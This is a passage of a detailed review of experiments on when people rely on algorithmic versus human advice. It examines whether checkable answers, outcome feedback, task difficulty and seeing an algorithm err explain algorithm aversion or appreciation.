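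The checkability of the outcomes cannot explain why the groups differed, because both groups answered the same questions, all of which had definite answers that would become known. The difficulty of checking doesn't explain it in any simple way either, since the professionals were, if anything, better placed to judge whether a geopolitical forecast was sensible, and they accepted less of the advice. Confidence in their own judgment is a more natural explanation, and it applies to human advice as well. The groups also differed in sex and age: 67 of the 70 professionals were men, and the professionals were seven years older on average.

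If participants had received feedback, it would not always have favoured the better adviser. The advice on both the cyber sanctions and Tesla questions came from the same forecasting tournament. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, and they were imposed two days before the year ended. It gave Tesla a 20% chance of reaching its target, and the company fell just short. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The advice scored 1.55 on the sanctions question and 0.08 on the Tesla question.

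### Jokes are subjective but easy to check

Jokes are a good test of whether people care about demonstrability or outcome feedback. They have almost no demonstrability, since nobody can prove to an unamused listener that a joke was funny, but they have nearly perfect outcome feedback.

In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues compared how well a computer recommender system and people predicted which jokes someone would find funny. People were averse to relying on the system even though it did better than strangers, friends and family members, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. The research used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*, a blog post that quotes an article in Forbes.

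If people accepted algorithms wherever the result soon becomes known, they should have accepted this one. The finding instead fits a version of the hypothesis based on demonstrability, or an explanation unrelated to checking, such as the belief that machines have no sense of humour.

A defender of the outcome-feedback explanation could answer that a listener who laughs at a joke still does not know whether a friend would have picked a funnier one. Someone choosing a joke recommender for the first time also has no feedback yet.

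Film recommendations suggest that people may become more willing to rely on algorithms for matters of taste over time. Judging a film is as personal as judging a joke, and viewers know almost as quickly whether they liked it. Logg and colleagues cite research from 2001 in which people relied on their friends over recommender systems for books and films. In 2019, Castelo and colleagues used Netflix as an example of a familiar algorithm that consumers rely on. Taste in films did not become more objective in those years, so repeated experience of good recommendations may have made people more willing to rely on them. The comparison is loose, however, because Netflix is also convenient and doesn't ask viewers to choose between its suggestions and a friend's.

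### Winter coats and other purchases

*Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts* (Longoni and Cian, 2022) describes a similar test in shopping. In research with more than 3,000 participants, people preferred AI recommendations when a product's practical qualities mattered most and human recommendations when pleasure did. Longoni and Cian attribute this to a widespread belief that AI gives better practical advice than people but worse advice about sensory experience.

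*When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them* (Weingarden, 2020) describes a study in which participants imagined buying a winter coat and rated the importance of practical attributes, such as breathability, and sensory ones, such as the type of fabric. The more they cared about the practical attributes, the more they preferred an AI assistant. But a shopper can feel the fabric in the shop, and has to wear the coat on a brisk walk to find out whether it breathes. Breathability is easier to measure in a laboratory, so in this study people's preferences followed the objectivity of the task rather than how easily they could check the quality before buying.

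Other results from the same research also support beliefs about ability as the explanation. Prompting people to consider the opposite of what they believed weakened the effect, even though it didn't make any product easier to assess. When people wanted a recommendation matched to their unique preferences, they preferred a human even for practical purchases. A meta-analysis described in MIT's *How we really judge AI* likewise treats perceived capability and the need for personalisation as the two conditions that matter.

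Resistance disappeared when AI assisted a human recommender instead of replacing one, but the combination did only as well as a human alone. Customers may simply have wanted a human involved, so the result does not clearly support checkability. It could still fit that explanation if the human was checking the AI's advice on the customer's behalf, as in the suggestion from Darden, the business school where Cian works, that companies let AI make a first recommendation that a person then "signs off" on.

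Studies of search and experience products come closer to varying whether a buyer can check a product before buying it. *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions to Products* (Mazzù, Andria and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments comparing AI with expert human recommenders. People were more inclined to follow the AI than the human for search products, but the source made no difference for experience products. Mazzù and colleagues also cite earlier work in which chatbots outperformed human service agents for search products. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which concerns reliance on AI relative to humans and not just reliance in general.

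The results changed when the human adviser was a "Super Expert", described as highly experienced, reputable and qualified. People then preferred the human for experience products and had no clear preference for search products. Preference shifted toward the human for both kinds of product, but AI still did relatively better for search products, which buyers could inspect. So the type of product and the standing of the human adviser both seem to matter, and a study that fixes only one of them could find algorithm appreciation, aversion or neither.

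These findings call for caution, partly because participants reported what they intended to do rather than what they did. Search and experience products also differ in more than when buyers can check them. The qualities of search products tend to be specifications, which people may expect a computer to handle well. Mazzù and colleagues attribute AI's advantage to its greater perceived transparency and credibility for search products, not to buyers' ability to catch its mistakes. They also found that, for search products, people rated a combination of AI and a Super Expert below either one alone, which fits poorly with Longoni and Cian's finding that adding a human helps.

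### Economic questions with labelled answers

Antoniou's work is closer to checkability than most research on objectivity, because its theoretical model treats a subjective judgment as one in which the evaluator gets only a blurred view of quality. An evaluator starts with beliefs about how able humans and algorithms are, then sees an answer, which gives some evidence of how good it is. The evaluator's bias toward the human is:

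bias toward human = [b / (b + s)] × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

Here b is the precision of the evaluator's prior belief about the answer's quality, and s is the precision of the evidence in the answer itself. Suppose someone believes humans are better by 10 points and dislikes neither source. If b and s are both 1, the bias is half of 10, or 5 points. If the evidence becomes four times as precise, the bias falls to one fifth of 10, or 2 points. With perfect evidence, the bias is zero. A dislike of algorithms worth 1 point would add 1 point to each of these figures, however precise the evidence.

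The formula is symmetrical, so easier checking would reduce appreciation as well as aversion. If the same person believed that algorithms were better by 10 points, the bias would go from −5 to −2 to 0. In this model, people who can check become more indifferent to the source, whereas the usual hypothesis is that they become more favourable to algorithms. The model would also explain how Logg and colleagues could find strong appreciation where nobody could check anything, if their participants already thought well of algorithms.

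To test the model, Antoniou recruited 349 people in Britain in March 2025 and asked each to judge whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some received objective questions with mathematical answers, and others received subjective questions that called for judgment about policy, such as whether a freeze on rents would ease a city's housing crisis. Participants read that the answers came from human economists or from AI chatbots, or read nothing about the source. The answers were the same under every label, and three of the five were correct. Each correct judgment earned 50 pence, and nobody received feedback during the task.

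The label made no detectable difference. People accepted economists' answers about 3 percentage points more often than chatbots' answers on subjective questions, and about 1 point less often on objective questions. Chance could easily produce either difference. But the experiment was small for its purpose, and Antoniou estimates that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting the effect it tested for. The results are compatible with a human advantage anywhere from about 6 points smaller to about 14 points larger on subjective questions than on objective ones.

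On objective questions, participants accepted more answers when they were told the source, and the increase was about the same for chatbots as for economists. They accepted about 34% of the answers when they did not know the source, 44% when told the answers came from economists, and 45% when told they came from chatbots. On subjective questions, naming the source had no clear effect.

The subjective questions may also have been easier to check than the objective ones, the reverse of what was intended. Even the subjective questions had official answers, because Antoniou counted an answer as correct when at least 70% of academic economists agreed on it. Participants given these questions judged on average 1.18 more of the five answers correctly than those given objective questions. One objective question concerns Robert, who has a free ticket to see Justin Bieber but could pay £40 for a Beyoncé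 concert that he values at £50. It asks how much he must value Bieber's performance to choose it. The answer is £10, because Beyoncé would leave him £10 better off, and anyone who sees this can demonstrate it with one subtraction. Participants were shown the answer £0. On questions of this kind, between a third and about half of them said the answer they saw was correct. Evidently, most participants could not check for themselves an answer that someone could demonstrate, so experiments that vary demonstrability, such as Prahl's, need tasks whose solutions people recognise when they see them.

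## What happens when a task has no demonstrably right answer?

If people accept algorithms because someone can show that the answers are right, they should return to human advisers on tasks where nobody can. Prahl tried to test this in the last of three studies in his 2018 dissertation by varying both the adviser and the task. *Out with the humans, in with the machines* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2021) later reported the results. At first, contrary to his prediction, participants used software advice more on the task he considered less demonstrable. But the two tasks barely differed in demonstrability, and experiments on counting crowds, setting bail and solving word puzzles provide better evidence.

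### Hospital gloves and famine relief

Prahl recruited people online and asked them to make 20 forecasts, each from a graph showing how a total had been divided between two items in the past. Two groups saw the same graphs with different stories. In one story, participants managed supplies for hospital operating rooms and decided, for example, what share of next month's latex gloves should be small. In the other, they planned humanitarian relief. One task was to divide a food shipment between two refugee camps in Uganda, using a graph of deaths from starvation in the camps. After Prahl removed incomplete and careless responses, 308 people remained in the hospital group and 367 in the relief group.

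The adviser was either a computer program built on ten years of records or "Logan Girard", a doctor with ten years of relevant experience. Participants made a forecast, saw the adviser's figure and revised their forecast. They then saw exactly how far off their own forecast and the advice had been, and were told that each percentage point of error cost the hospital $1,000 or, in the relief task, meant 100 deaths. The experiment's software set the advice relative to each participant's forecast, so everyone received equally good advice. In the first ten rounds, the advice was better than the participant's own forecast eight times and worse twice. After ten rounds, everyone got a new adviser, sometimes of the other kind.

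In the relief task, people gave the doctor's and the software's advice weights that did not detectably differ, although they had been expected to use the software less. In the first ten rounds of the hospital task, they gave the doctor's advice an average weight of 0.54 and the software's 0.50. The software's advice carried about 0.04 more weight in the relief task than in the hospital task.

This pattern is the opposite of the prediction, but the evidence for a real reversal is weak. If the task had no effect on the gap between the advisers, chance would still produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. In the last ten rounds, neither the task nor the kind of adviser had a detectable effect on how much people used the advice.

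In both tasks, participants rated the doctor as more expert than the software and the doctor's advice as more useful and appropriate. The task affected these ratings only when one kind of adviser replaced the other. Ratings of expertise and usefulness fell most when software replaced a doctor in the relief task, yet participants used the software's advice about as much as before.

Prahl suggests that the ratings and the behaviour may reflect judgments of different skills. Participants may have felt that a doctor understood what the deaths meant, but thought that either adviser could read a graph better than they could.

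### What the two stories changed

The study is a poor test of demonstrability, as participants' own ratings of the tasks show. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the task had "no right answers" was 2.64 in the relief group and 2.35 in the hospital group. Both groups mostly disagreed with the statement, and their averages differed by only a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the relief group would agree more than a randomly chosen person from the hospital group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

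The stories had a far larger effect on how participants saw the moral stakes. Average agreement that the decisions were more about human life than money was 5.57 in the relief group and 2.94 in the hospital group. By the same calculation, a person from the relief group would agree more than a person from the hospital group about 90% of the time. The relief group also agreed somewhat more that the decisions called for compassion.

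The feedback made the two tasks even more alike. After every round, both groups read how far off a forecast had been, such as 3%, which showed them that it had a right answer. The study therefore held outcome feedback constant. It also did little to vary demonstrability, because both tasks were forecasts, and nobody can demonstrate in advance that a forecast is right. A relief task with no demonstrable answer might have asked whether to send food to the camp with more deaths or to the one where each sack would save more lives, a question that no error score could have settled.

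The study is therefore better evidence about moral stakes than about checkability. It suggests that people will take life-and-death advice from a program about as readily as from a doctor, at least when they can see the program's record building up.

A supplementary experiment came closer to testing another requirement of demonstrability, that someone can explain why an answer is right. Prahl added a short reason to each piece of advice on business forecasts, such as "The data trends point to" or "A gut feeling leads me to suggest". The reasons had no detectable effect on how much people used either adviser. However, none of them contained anything a participant could check, and an explanation that did might have had an effect.

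### Counting small and large crowds

An estimate of a crowd's size takes longer to check when the crowd is larger. At one head per second, counting 15 people takes 15 seconds and counting 5,000 takes 83 minutes. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments that used photographs across this range, with about 1,500 participants in total. Each easy picture was an enlarged quarter of a hard one, so it showed fewer people. Participants estimated the number of people, received advice and estimated again. Some read that the advice came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images", and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people.

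The experiments were designed to vary difficulty, but they therefore also varied how hard the advice was to check. The preference for the algorithm was stronger for large crowds, although it should have been strongest for small ones if people accept algorithms where checking is easy. In the first experiment, with 530 people, the weight of advice was about 0.11 higher under the algorithm label for small crowds, and this advantage grew by 0.036 for large ones. In the second, 514 people each received advice from both sources. They showed no clear preference for small crowds, but the algorithm's advantage grew by 0.038 for large ones.

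In those two experiments, the advice was always the true count. In the third, half of the advice was twice the true count. People gave the doubled figures less weight, and the drop was larger for the algorithm (about 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). Participants had to notice for themselves that a figure looked wrong, without an error score like the one in the forecasting study.

Participants relied on the algorithm more for hard pictures, but they seem to have noticed its bad advice mainly on the easy ones. The difference between the weights they gave good and bad advice was about 0.15 smaller for hard pictures than for easy ones, so it almost disappeared.

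The extra preference for the algorithm on hard pictures was small but almost the same size in all three experiments. However, Bogert and colleagues note that Logg and colleagues found no effect of difficulty, and that in a 2020 study of forecasters, people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. The participants in the crowd experiments were paid online workers, who may have been more comfortable with technology than most people.

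### Captions and bail

Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, compared crowd counting with two tasks that have no demonstrably right answer. In one, 419 people wrote captions for ten pictures. The easy pictures were landscapes that needed an accurate caption, and the hard ones were *New Yorker* cartoons that needed a funny one. Participants then saw a recommended caption and could keep their own, adjust it, write a new one or adopt the recommendation. For the cartoons, the recommendation was the caption that had won the magazine's contest.

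The other task was to set bail, the money a defendant must pay to stay out of jail before trial. Bogert chose it because the defendant's interest in freedom conflicts with the public's interest in safety. He took the cases from recordings of real hearings, and 353 people named an amount for each. They then read "the correct bail" according to either an algorithm trained on 5,000 similar cases or the average of 5,000 people. To vary difficulty, he told participants that a judge had found the case easy or hard, but he assigned these descriptions at random.

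| Task | Can someone demonstrate the answer? | Participants | Effect of the algorithm label | Did the effect grow on hard items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a crowd (first experiment) | Yes, with enough effort | 530 | Weight of advice 0.108 higher | Yes, by 0.036 |
| Captioning a picture | No | 419 | None detected | No |
| Setting bail | No | 353 | None detected (estimate 0.029) | No |

This pattern supports the weakest version of the checkability hypothesis, since people favoured the algorithm on the task with a demonstrable answer and not on the other two. When Bogert pooled the three experiments, the algorithm's advantage was about 0.08 to 0.11 greater for counting than for captions, depending on how he balanced the samples. The exact size means little because he had to convert caption choices into numbers, for example by counting an adjusted caption as a weight of 0.33.

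But when there was no right answer, people treated the algorithm and the crowd about equally, unlike the participants who preferred friends or strangers to a computer for choosing jokes. The bail estimate is compatible with anything from a slight preference for the crowd (−0.04) to a moderate preference for the algorithm (0.10).

Other differences between the tasks could explain the results. Bail decisions involve punishment and fairness, and captions need a sense of humour. Bogert suggests that people may worry about seeming callous if they let an algorithm decide whether a defendant goes free, a worry that doesn't arise when they count heads. The test of difficulty was also weaker for bail. Participants spent about 31% longer on the cases described as hard, but three judges told Bogert they found all bail decisions about equally difficult.

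### Puzzles with answers that are easy to recognise

The size of a large crowd is hard to estimate, and the estimate is hard to check. A better test of demonstrability would use problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, like the puzzle from Kahneman and Klein about "dive", "light" and "rocket". In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) gave each of 154 people 18 puzzles of this kind.

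One puzzle asked for a word that goes with "cross", "rain" and "tie". The answer is "bow". Half of the advice was correct, and the other half was based on a word that fitted only two of the three clues. "Hair", for instance, goes with "cross" and "tie" but not with "rain". Anyone could find the mistake in seconds by checking the suggestion against each clue, even without having solved the puzzle.

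The experiment varied whether advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm or from other people, but not how easily participants could check an answer. Participants changed their answers 31% of the time when they believed the advice came from an algorithm and 18% of the time when they believed it came from other people, which suggests they weren't judging it purely by checking it. They were also more confident after advice labelled as an algorithm's. Even when that advice was wrong, it left them about as confident as correct advice labelled as other people's.

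The participants who received algorithmic advice finished with fewer correct answers than the other group, 66.5% compared with 79.7%. In the counts that Bogert and colleagues report, the groups already differed before they received any advice, with about 59% of answers right in the algorithm group and about 73% in the other. Advice then improved accuracy by about 8 points in the algorithm group and 7 points in the other, so labeling the advice as algorithmic did little to lower overall accuracy. The initial difference is a simpler explanation for the final gap than the danger of relying on algorithms that Bogert and colleagues describe. The algorithm group may have been weaker at the puzzles by chance, or may have tried less hard because they knew an algorithm would help.

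The poor start also exaggerates the label's effect on how often people changed their minds, because people with more wrong answers have more to change. Participants changed about 68% of their wrong first answers under the algorithm label and 60% under the crowd label, so the preference for the algorithm is smaller on this comparison. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first answer was right and for other factors, the odds of a change were still nearly twice as high under the algorithm label.

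There is some evidence that the algorithm group was less careful. When participants replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right 40% of the time in the algorithm group and 55% in the other. But weaker puzzle-solvers would probably also be worse at recognising a solution. And in a third of the rounds, the advice was only a probability that the participant's own answer was correct, so participants had no new word to test.

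### Detecting machine-written news

The question of whether a machine wrote a news article does have a right answer, but readers usually can't establish it by reading the article. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised February 2026) studies how people take advice on this question. In the main experiment, 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. Ten articles were written entirely by humans, ten entirely by GPT-2, an early language model, and ten began with human text that GPT-2 continued.

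After each estimate, participants saw either another participant's first estimate or one by GPT-4, a more advanced language model, and could then revise their own. They saw no results until the end of the experiment and could not use their phones or the internet. The two sources were almost equally accurate, with both missing the true percentage by about 28 points on average. Participants still relied more on GPT-4 than on their peers, even though they could not demonstrate the right answer.

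Each source gave its own estimates, so the advice differed in content as well as in label. The researchers also asked GPT-4 how "real" each article was, which is not quite the same as asking how much of it a human wrote.

Fu and Hanaki expected people to rely more on advice for the mixed articles, reasoning that judging a proportion is harder than recognising text that is wholly human or wholly artificial. Reliance did not rise. However, the mix of human and machine text had no consistent effect on accuracy either, so the mixed articles may not have been harder. If they weren't, the experiment didn't test whether difficulty increases reliance.

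In an additional experiment, participants relied more on advice from linguists than on advice from their peers. Their reliance on the linguists was lower than reliance on ChatGPT in the main experiment, but higher than reliance on ChatGPT in the additional one. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI changed over time.

### Can't check, or don't trust themselves?

A harder task usually makes advice more difficult to check and makes people less sure of their own answers. Either change could make them rely more on advice, but only the first is a change in checkability.

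Self-doubt explains a good part of why people take more advice on hard tasks. In the first crowd experiment, participants were less confident about the hard pictures and gave advice on them about 0.13 more weight. When Bogert and colleagues adjusted for confidence and other characteristics, the difference fell to 0.08. The pattern was clearer in the caption task. People took more advice on cartoons than on landscapes, whichever label the advice carried, but a similar adjustment left no detectable difference. People who were unsure of a caption were much more likely to take the recommendation. Across all three of Bogert's tasks, people's confidence in their first answer predicted their use of advice better than the task, its difficulty or the source of the advice did.

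Self-doubt alone does not explain why people would rely more on an algorithm than on other people, because someone who distrusts their own estimate has a reason to listen to any competent adviser. In the crowd experiments, participants still relied more on the algorithm than on other people for hard pictures after the researchers adjusted for confidence.

People favoured the algorithm on the word puzzles, where a suggested word was easy to check, but showed no detectable preference on captions or bail, where nobody can demonstrate the right answer. If people turned to algorithms because they couldn't check an answer, the preference should have been strongest on captions and bail, so being unable to check doesn't explain it either.

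A more plausible explanation is that people use their own difficulty with a task to judge how well others would do. Someone who can't estimate a crowd of 3,000 may reasonably suspect that 5,000 other people can't either, but has no such reason to doubt a program built to count. This would also explain why participants preferred algorithms to their peers for counting crowds and judging articles, while Prahl's participants did not prefer software to an experienced doctor. None of these experiments tested the idea directly, but researchers could do so by telling participants how accurate other people had been on the hard pictures. If the explanation is right, learning that others had done well should weaken their preference for the algorithm, even though the pictures would be no easier to check.

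## Does seeing how an algorithm performed make people use it more?

Participants who counted crowds or solved word puzzles weren't shown the adviser's record, so they had to guess how good the advice was. In the best-known experiments that did show people an algorithm's record, seeing a good record made people use the algorithm less. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people avoid algorithms because they can't tell how well the algorithms perform. Later experiments found both effects, depending on how good the record was, how people had learned about it and whether they had a chance to change their minds.

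### Five studies of watching a model forecast

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies. The first was the admissions experiment described earlier, in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own. Two more studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, used the same four groups but asked people to estimate where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. In another, 354 people did the admissions task but chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant. In the remaining study, all 206 people saw both the model's results and their own, and only the rules for earning the bonus varied.

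Two tutorials that reanalyse the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, report how many people chose the model in the first admissions study and the larger airline study.

| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model for admissions | Chose the model for airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts and the results | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
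| The model's forecasts and the results | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both sets of forecasts and the results | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing how the model performed reduced the share of people who chose it from 64% to 24% in the admissions study and from 57% to 43% in the airline study. Yet people's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task.

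Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 participants who saw both records saw the model outperform the human. Even these 610 chose the model less often than participants who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study the difference could have been due to chance.

Seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose its forecasts over another participant's, so pride in their own forecasts cannot fully explain the effect. But confidence in their own ability did matter. When the bonus required forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5, participants were more confident in themselves and fewer chose the model, though their confidence in the model was about the same.

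The larger airline study was a direct replication of the smaller one. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it to rule out chance, because some similar studies had given weaker results.

### More accurate beliefs, worse choices

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first admissions study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. In the larger airline study, the averages were 3.75 and 3.34. Seeing their own errors barely changed participants' confidence in themselves.

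Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. In the first admissions study, the model came within five percentiles of the truth, close enough to earn the bonus, about 18% of the time, while participants did so 14% of the time. People who had seen no forecasts estimated the model's rate at 47%. Those who had seen the model's results estimated it at 28%, which was still too high but much closer to the actual rate.

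People may choose a human forecaster over a model even when they think the model is slightly better. On average, participants who had seen both records thought that the model came within five percentiles 37% of the time and that they did so 32% of the time, yet only 23% of them had chosen the model. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

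### Why these studies do not settle the question

This is the strongest evidence for the prediction that checking puts people off algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned the feedback at random, kept the task the same, paid participants for accuracy and found the effect in two different subject areas. Their results are the opposite of what we would expect if outcome feedback always made people more willing to accept a better algorithm.

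But the studies varied only what participants had seen of each forecaster's past performance. Every question was checkable in every group, because the applicants' class ranks and the states' passenger numbers were already on record, and participants knew that their bonuses depended on these figures. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether people would have been less willing to use the model if nobody could ever score its forecasts.

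Participants who saw only their own results learned the true answers but not how the model would have done. In the admissions study, they chose the model about as often as people who had seen no results, and in the airline study they chose it slightly more often. So the drop seems to have come from seeing the model's errors, not from outcome feedback in general.

Seeing those errors may also put people off less when the errors are smaller. The share choosing the model fell by 40 percentage points in the admissions study, where the model missed by an average of about 23 percentiles. It fell by 14 points in the larger airline study, where the model missed by about 4 places out of 50. The comparison is only suggestive, because the admissions participants came to a university laboratory and chose a forecaster for ten estimates, while the airline participants were online workers choosing for one.

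Dietvorst and colleagues accept that seeing a good enough record would make people use an algorithm more. Their example is Nate Silver's statistical model, which correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. Some journalists had dismissed the model before the vote, and many celebrated it afterwards. But few forecasting problems allow a perfect score, and Dietvorst and colleagues doubt that the enthusiasm would extend to models that sometimes miss.

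### Feedback on speed dates

In a different kind of experiment, feedback increased reliance. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments in which 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants saw each person's age and race, how the two had rated each other on qualities such as attractiveness and humour, and how similar their interests were. They gave a probability for each couple, then revised it after seeing the prediction of an AI model that was right about 79% of the time.

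Half of the groups learned after each revision what the couple had actually decided. The experiments also varied whether participants saw a bar chart explaining which facts most influenced the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple.

Outcome feedback raised the average weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations had smaller effects, roughly 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations, which were not reliable. These explanations show what the model used but don't let the reader check whether the prediction is correct, so this result is little evidence of how checking a prediction before acting on it would affect people.

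Accuracy improved less than reliance did. Feedback reduced participants' errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the reduction was about 0.05, which chance could easily explain. Accuracy improved less than reliance partly because feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's prediction rose from about 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from about 3% to 7%.

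These extreme revisions also make the rise in reliance harder to interpret. Someone who first predicts 60%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 20% has a weight of advice of 2. Seeing that each couple either did or did not want a second date may have encouraged people to make predictions closer to 0% or 100%, which would raise the average weight even if they did not trust the AI more. Ahn and colleagues interpret going past the advice as excessive trust, but their measure cannot distinguish excessive trust from a greater willingness to make extreme predictions.

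Errors still put people off in these experiments. When participants had followed the AI and its prediction turned out to be further from the truth than their own first one, they relied on it much less afterwards and often moved in the opposite direction. On average, the AI's successes evidently increased reliance more than its errors reduced it. The result might have been different with an AI that was wrong more often.

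The experiments varied the feedback participants received on outcomes, but every couple's decision was already known and participants were paid according to it. The experiments included no human adviser, so they can't show whether feedback increases reliance on algorithms more than reliance on people.

### Do people forgive humans more easily?

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, compared human and automated forecasting advice. Participants did not generally use the human advice more, but after bad advice they reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one. They also felt they had much more in common with the human adviser, even though the experiment gave them no relationship with either. The crowd-counting experiment with doubled figures found a similar but small difference.

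High expectations of algorithms are a common explanation for this unequal forgiveness. In the larger airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. They also overestimated themselves, expecting about 17 exact answers when the true average was 2. Seeing results cut both expectations roughly in half, to about 15 for people who saw the model's forecasts and 8 for those who saw their own. Expectations of the model fell further in absolute terms because they had started higher.

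People were also only slightly more forgiving of the stranger than of the model in the study where they chose between the two. Confidence in the model was 3.30 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.86 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in the stranger was 3.11 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.79 among those who had seen only the stranger's. The stranger made larger errors, so equal treatment would have meant a bigger drop for the stranger, but confidence in the stranger was still lower among people who had seen those errors.

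An error can reduce people's reliance on an adviser only if they notice it. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people preferred an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, even after seeing it err. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, cite the same study as evidence that people keep following incorrect advice when they cannot tell that it is wrong. On the second reading, the study would illustrate how people can keep relying on advice they cannot effectively check, and it would be a poor test of whether they forgive errors.

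### Recovery after a mistake

An experiment that gives people only one choice can't show whether they return to an algorithm after it makes a mistake. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed 87 people through ten rounds of a game in which they managed flood defences. In each round they forecast the water level of a river, saw a forecast from an "algorithm" or an "expert", revised their own and learned the true level. Every centimetre of error cost them tokens that were worth money. The two advisers gave identical forecasts. The first forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost 30% of a participant's initial tokens. The other nine were good.

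After the first mistake, the weight participants gave to advice changed by almost the same amount for the algorithm and the expert between the first round and the second, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference of 0.2 in either direction. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's. If the label had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, or about 4% after adjusting for participants' initial expectations.

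This evidence is promising but weak. Leffrang and colleagues calculated the weight of advice without regard to direction, so someone who moved away from the advice would have seemed to follow it. They also displayed each adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods beside every forecast, so participants saw the first mistake alongside a longer record and may have concluded that it was unusual. Participants also kept seeing the adviser's forecasts whether or not they used them, which ruled out the "hot stove" effect.

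Seeing an algorithm improve may also make people more willing to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people thought humans were better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people believe an algorithm will keep making the same error, one mistake is a good reason to avoid it. Berger and colleagues tested this idea in a forecasting task with 452 people. They varied whether the adviser was human or an algorithm, whether participants had seen the adviser's past performance, and whether that performance improved.

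Participants relied about equally on human and algorithmic advisers whose performance they had not seen. Seeing an algorithm err reduced reliance on it, much as in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, but this effect disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved. But an improving adviser's recent forecasts are more accurate than its early ones, so people may have responded to its recent accuracy rather than its ability to learn.

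*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments in which 1,167 people made financial or healthcare decisions for money. People used algorithms more when a label described the algorithms as learning. The label showed no results and did not make any answer easier to check, so checkability does not explain its effect. It may have worked by changing what people thought an error meant for the algorithm's future performance.

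That could matter for AI assistants, since developers regularly replace their models. A user might dismiss a mistake as the fault of an older version or assume that the new version will repeat it. The experiments on forecasting advice do not show which reaction is more common. Asking a chatbot open-ended questions also gives a user a much less orderly record of its performance than a list of forecasts and results would.

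Longer experience with an algorithm can make people use it less. *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* describes two studies in which 427 people predicted exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days with help from inaccurate advice. Engineers used the inaccurate algorithm less as time went on, which is a step towards appropriate reliance given its poor record.

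### Being told an accuracy rate

An accuracy rate summarises many outcomes in one figure, so it can reveal an advantage that would be hard to notice case by case. It also lets people judge an adviser without seeing its individual mistakes. But they have to trust whoever measured the rate, and they can see from any rate below 100% that the adviser is sometimes wrong.

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) tested the effect of showing people an adviser's accuracy rate. Participants imagined that they owned a house and estimated its value from photographs, a description and the prices of similar properties. They then received an estimate from either a website's algorithm or an estate agent. Some also saw a high but imperfect accuracy rate for that adviser. Half the participants needed the value to decide whether to sell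 the house, and half needed it for a small-business loan application.

When people were deciding whether to sell, seeing the accuracy rate increased their reliance on both the estate agent and the algorithm. When they were applying for a loan, it still increased reliance on the estate agent but had a much smaller effect on reliance on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who may have to justify a figure to someone else examine the evidence more critically, and so pay more attention to the algorithm's imperfections.

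The gain from showing the accuracy rate may also have been small because people already valued the algorithm for seeming impartial. Even without an accuracy rate, participants relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for the sale. In a further experiment on the loan application, telling people to aim for objectivity instead of accuracy strengthened their preference for the algorithm over the human.

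The experiment varied the information participants received about the adviser's past accuracy, but not whether they could check its current estimate. All participants could compare the estimate with the prices of similar houses, but they never learned what the house was really worth. No group saw individual errors, so the experiment cannot show directly whether a summary works better than a list of hits and misses. Ahn and colleagues cite other research in which a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy both affected people's trust in it.

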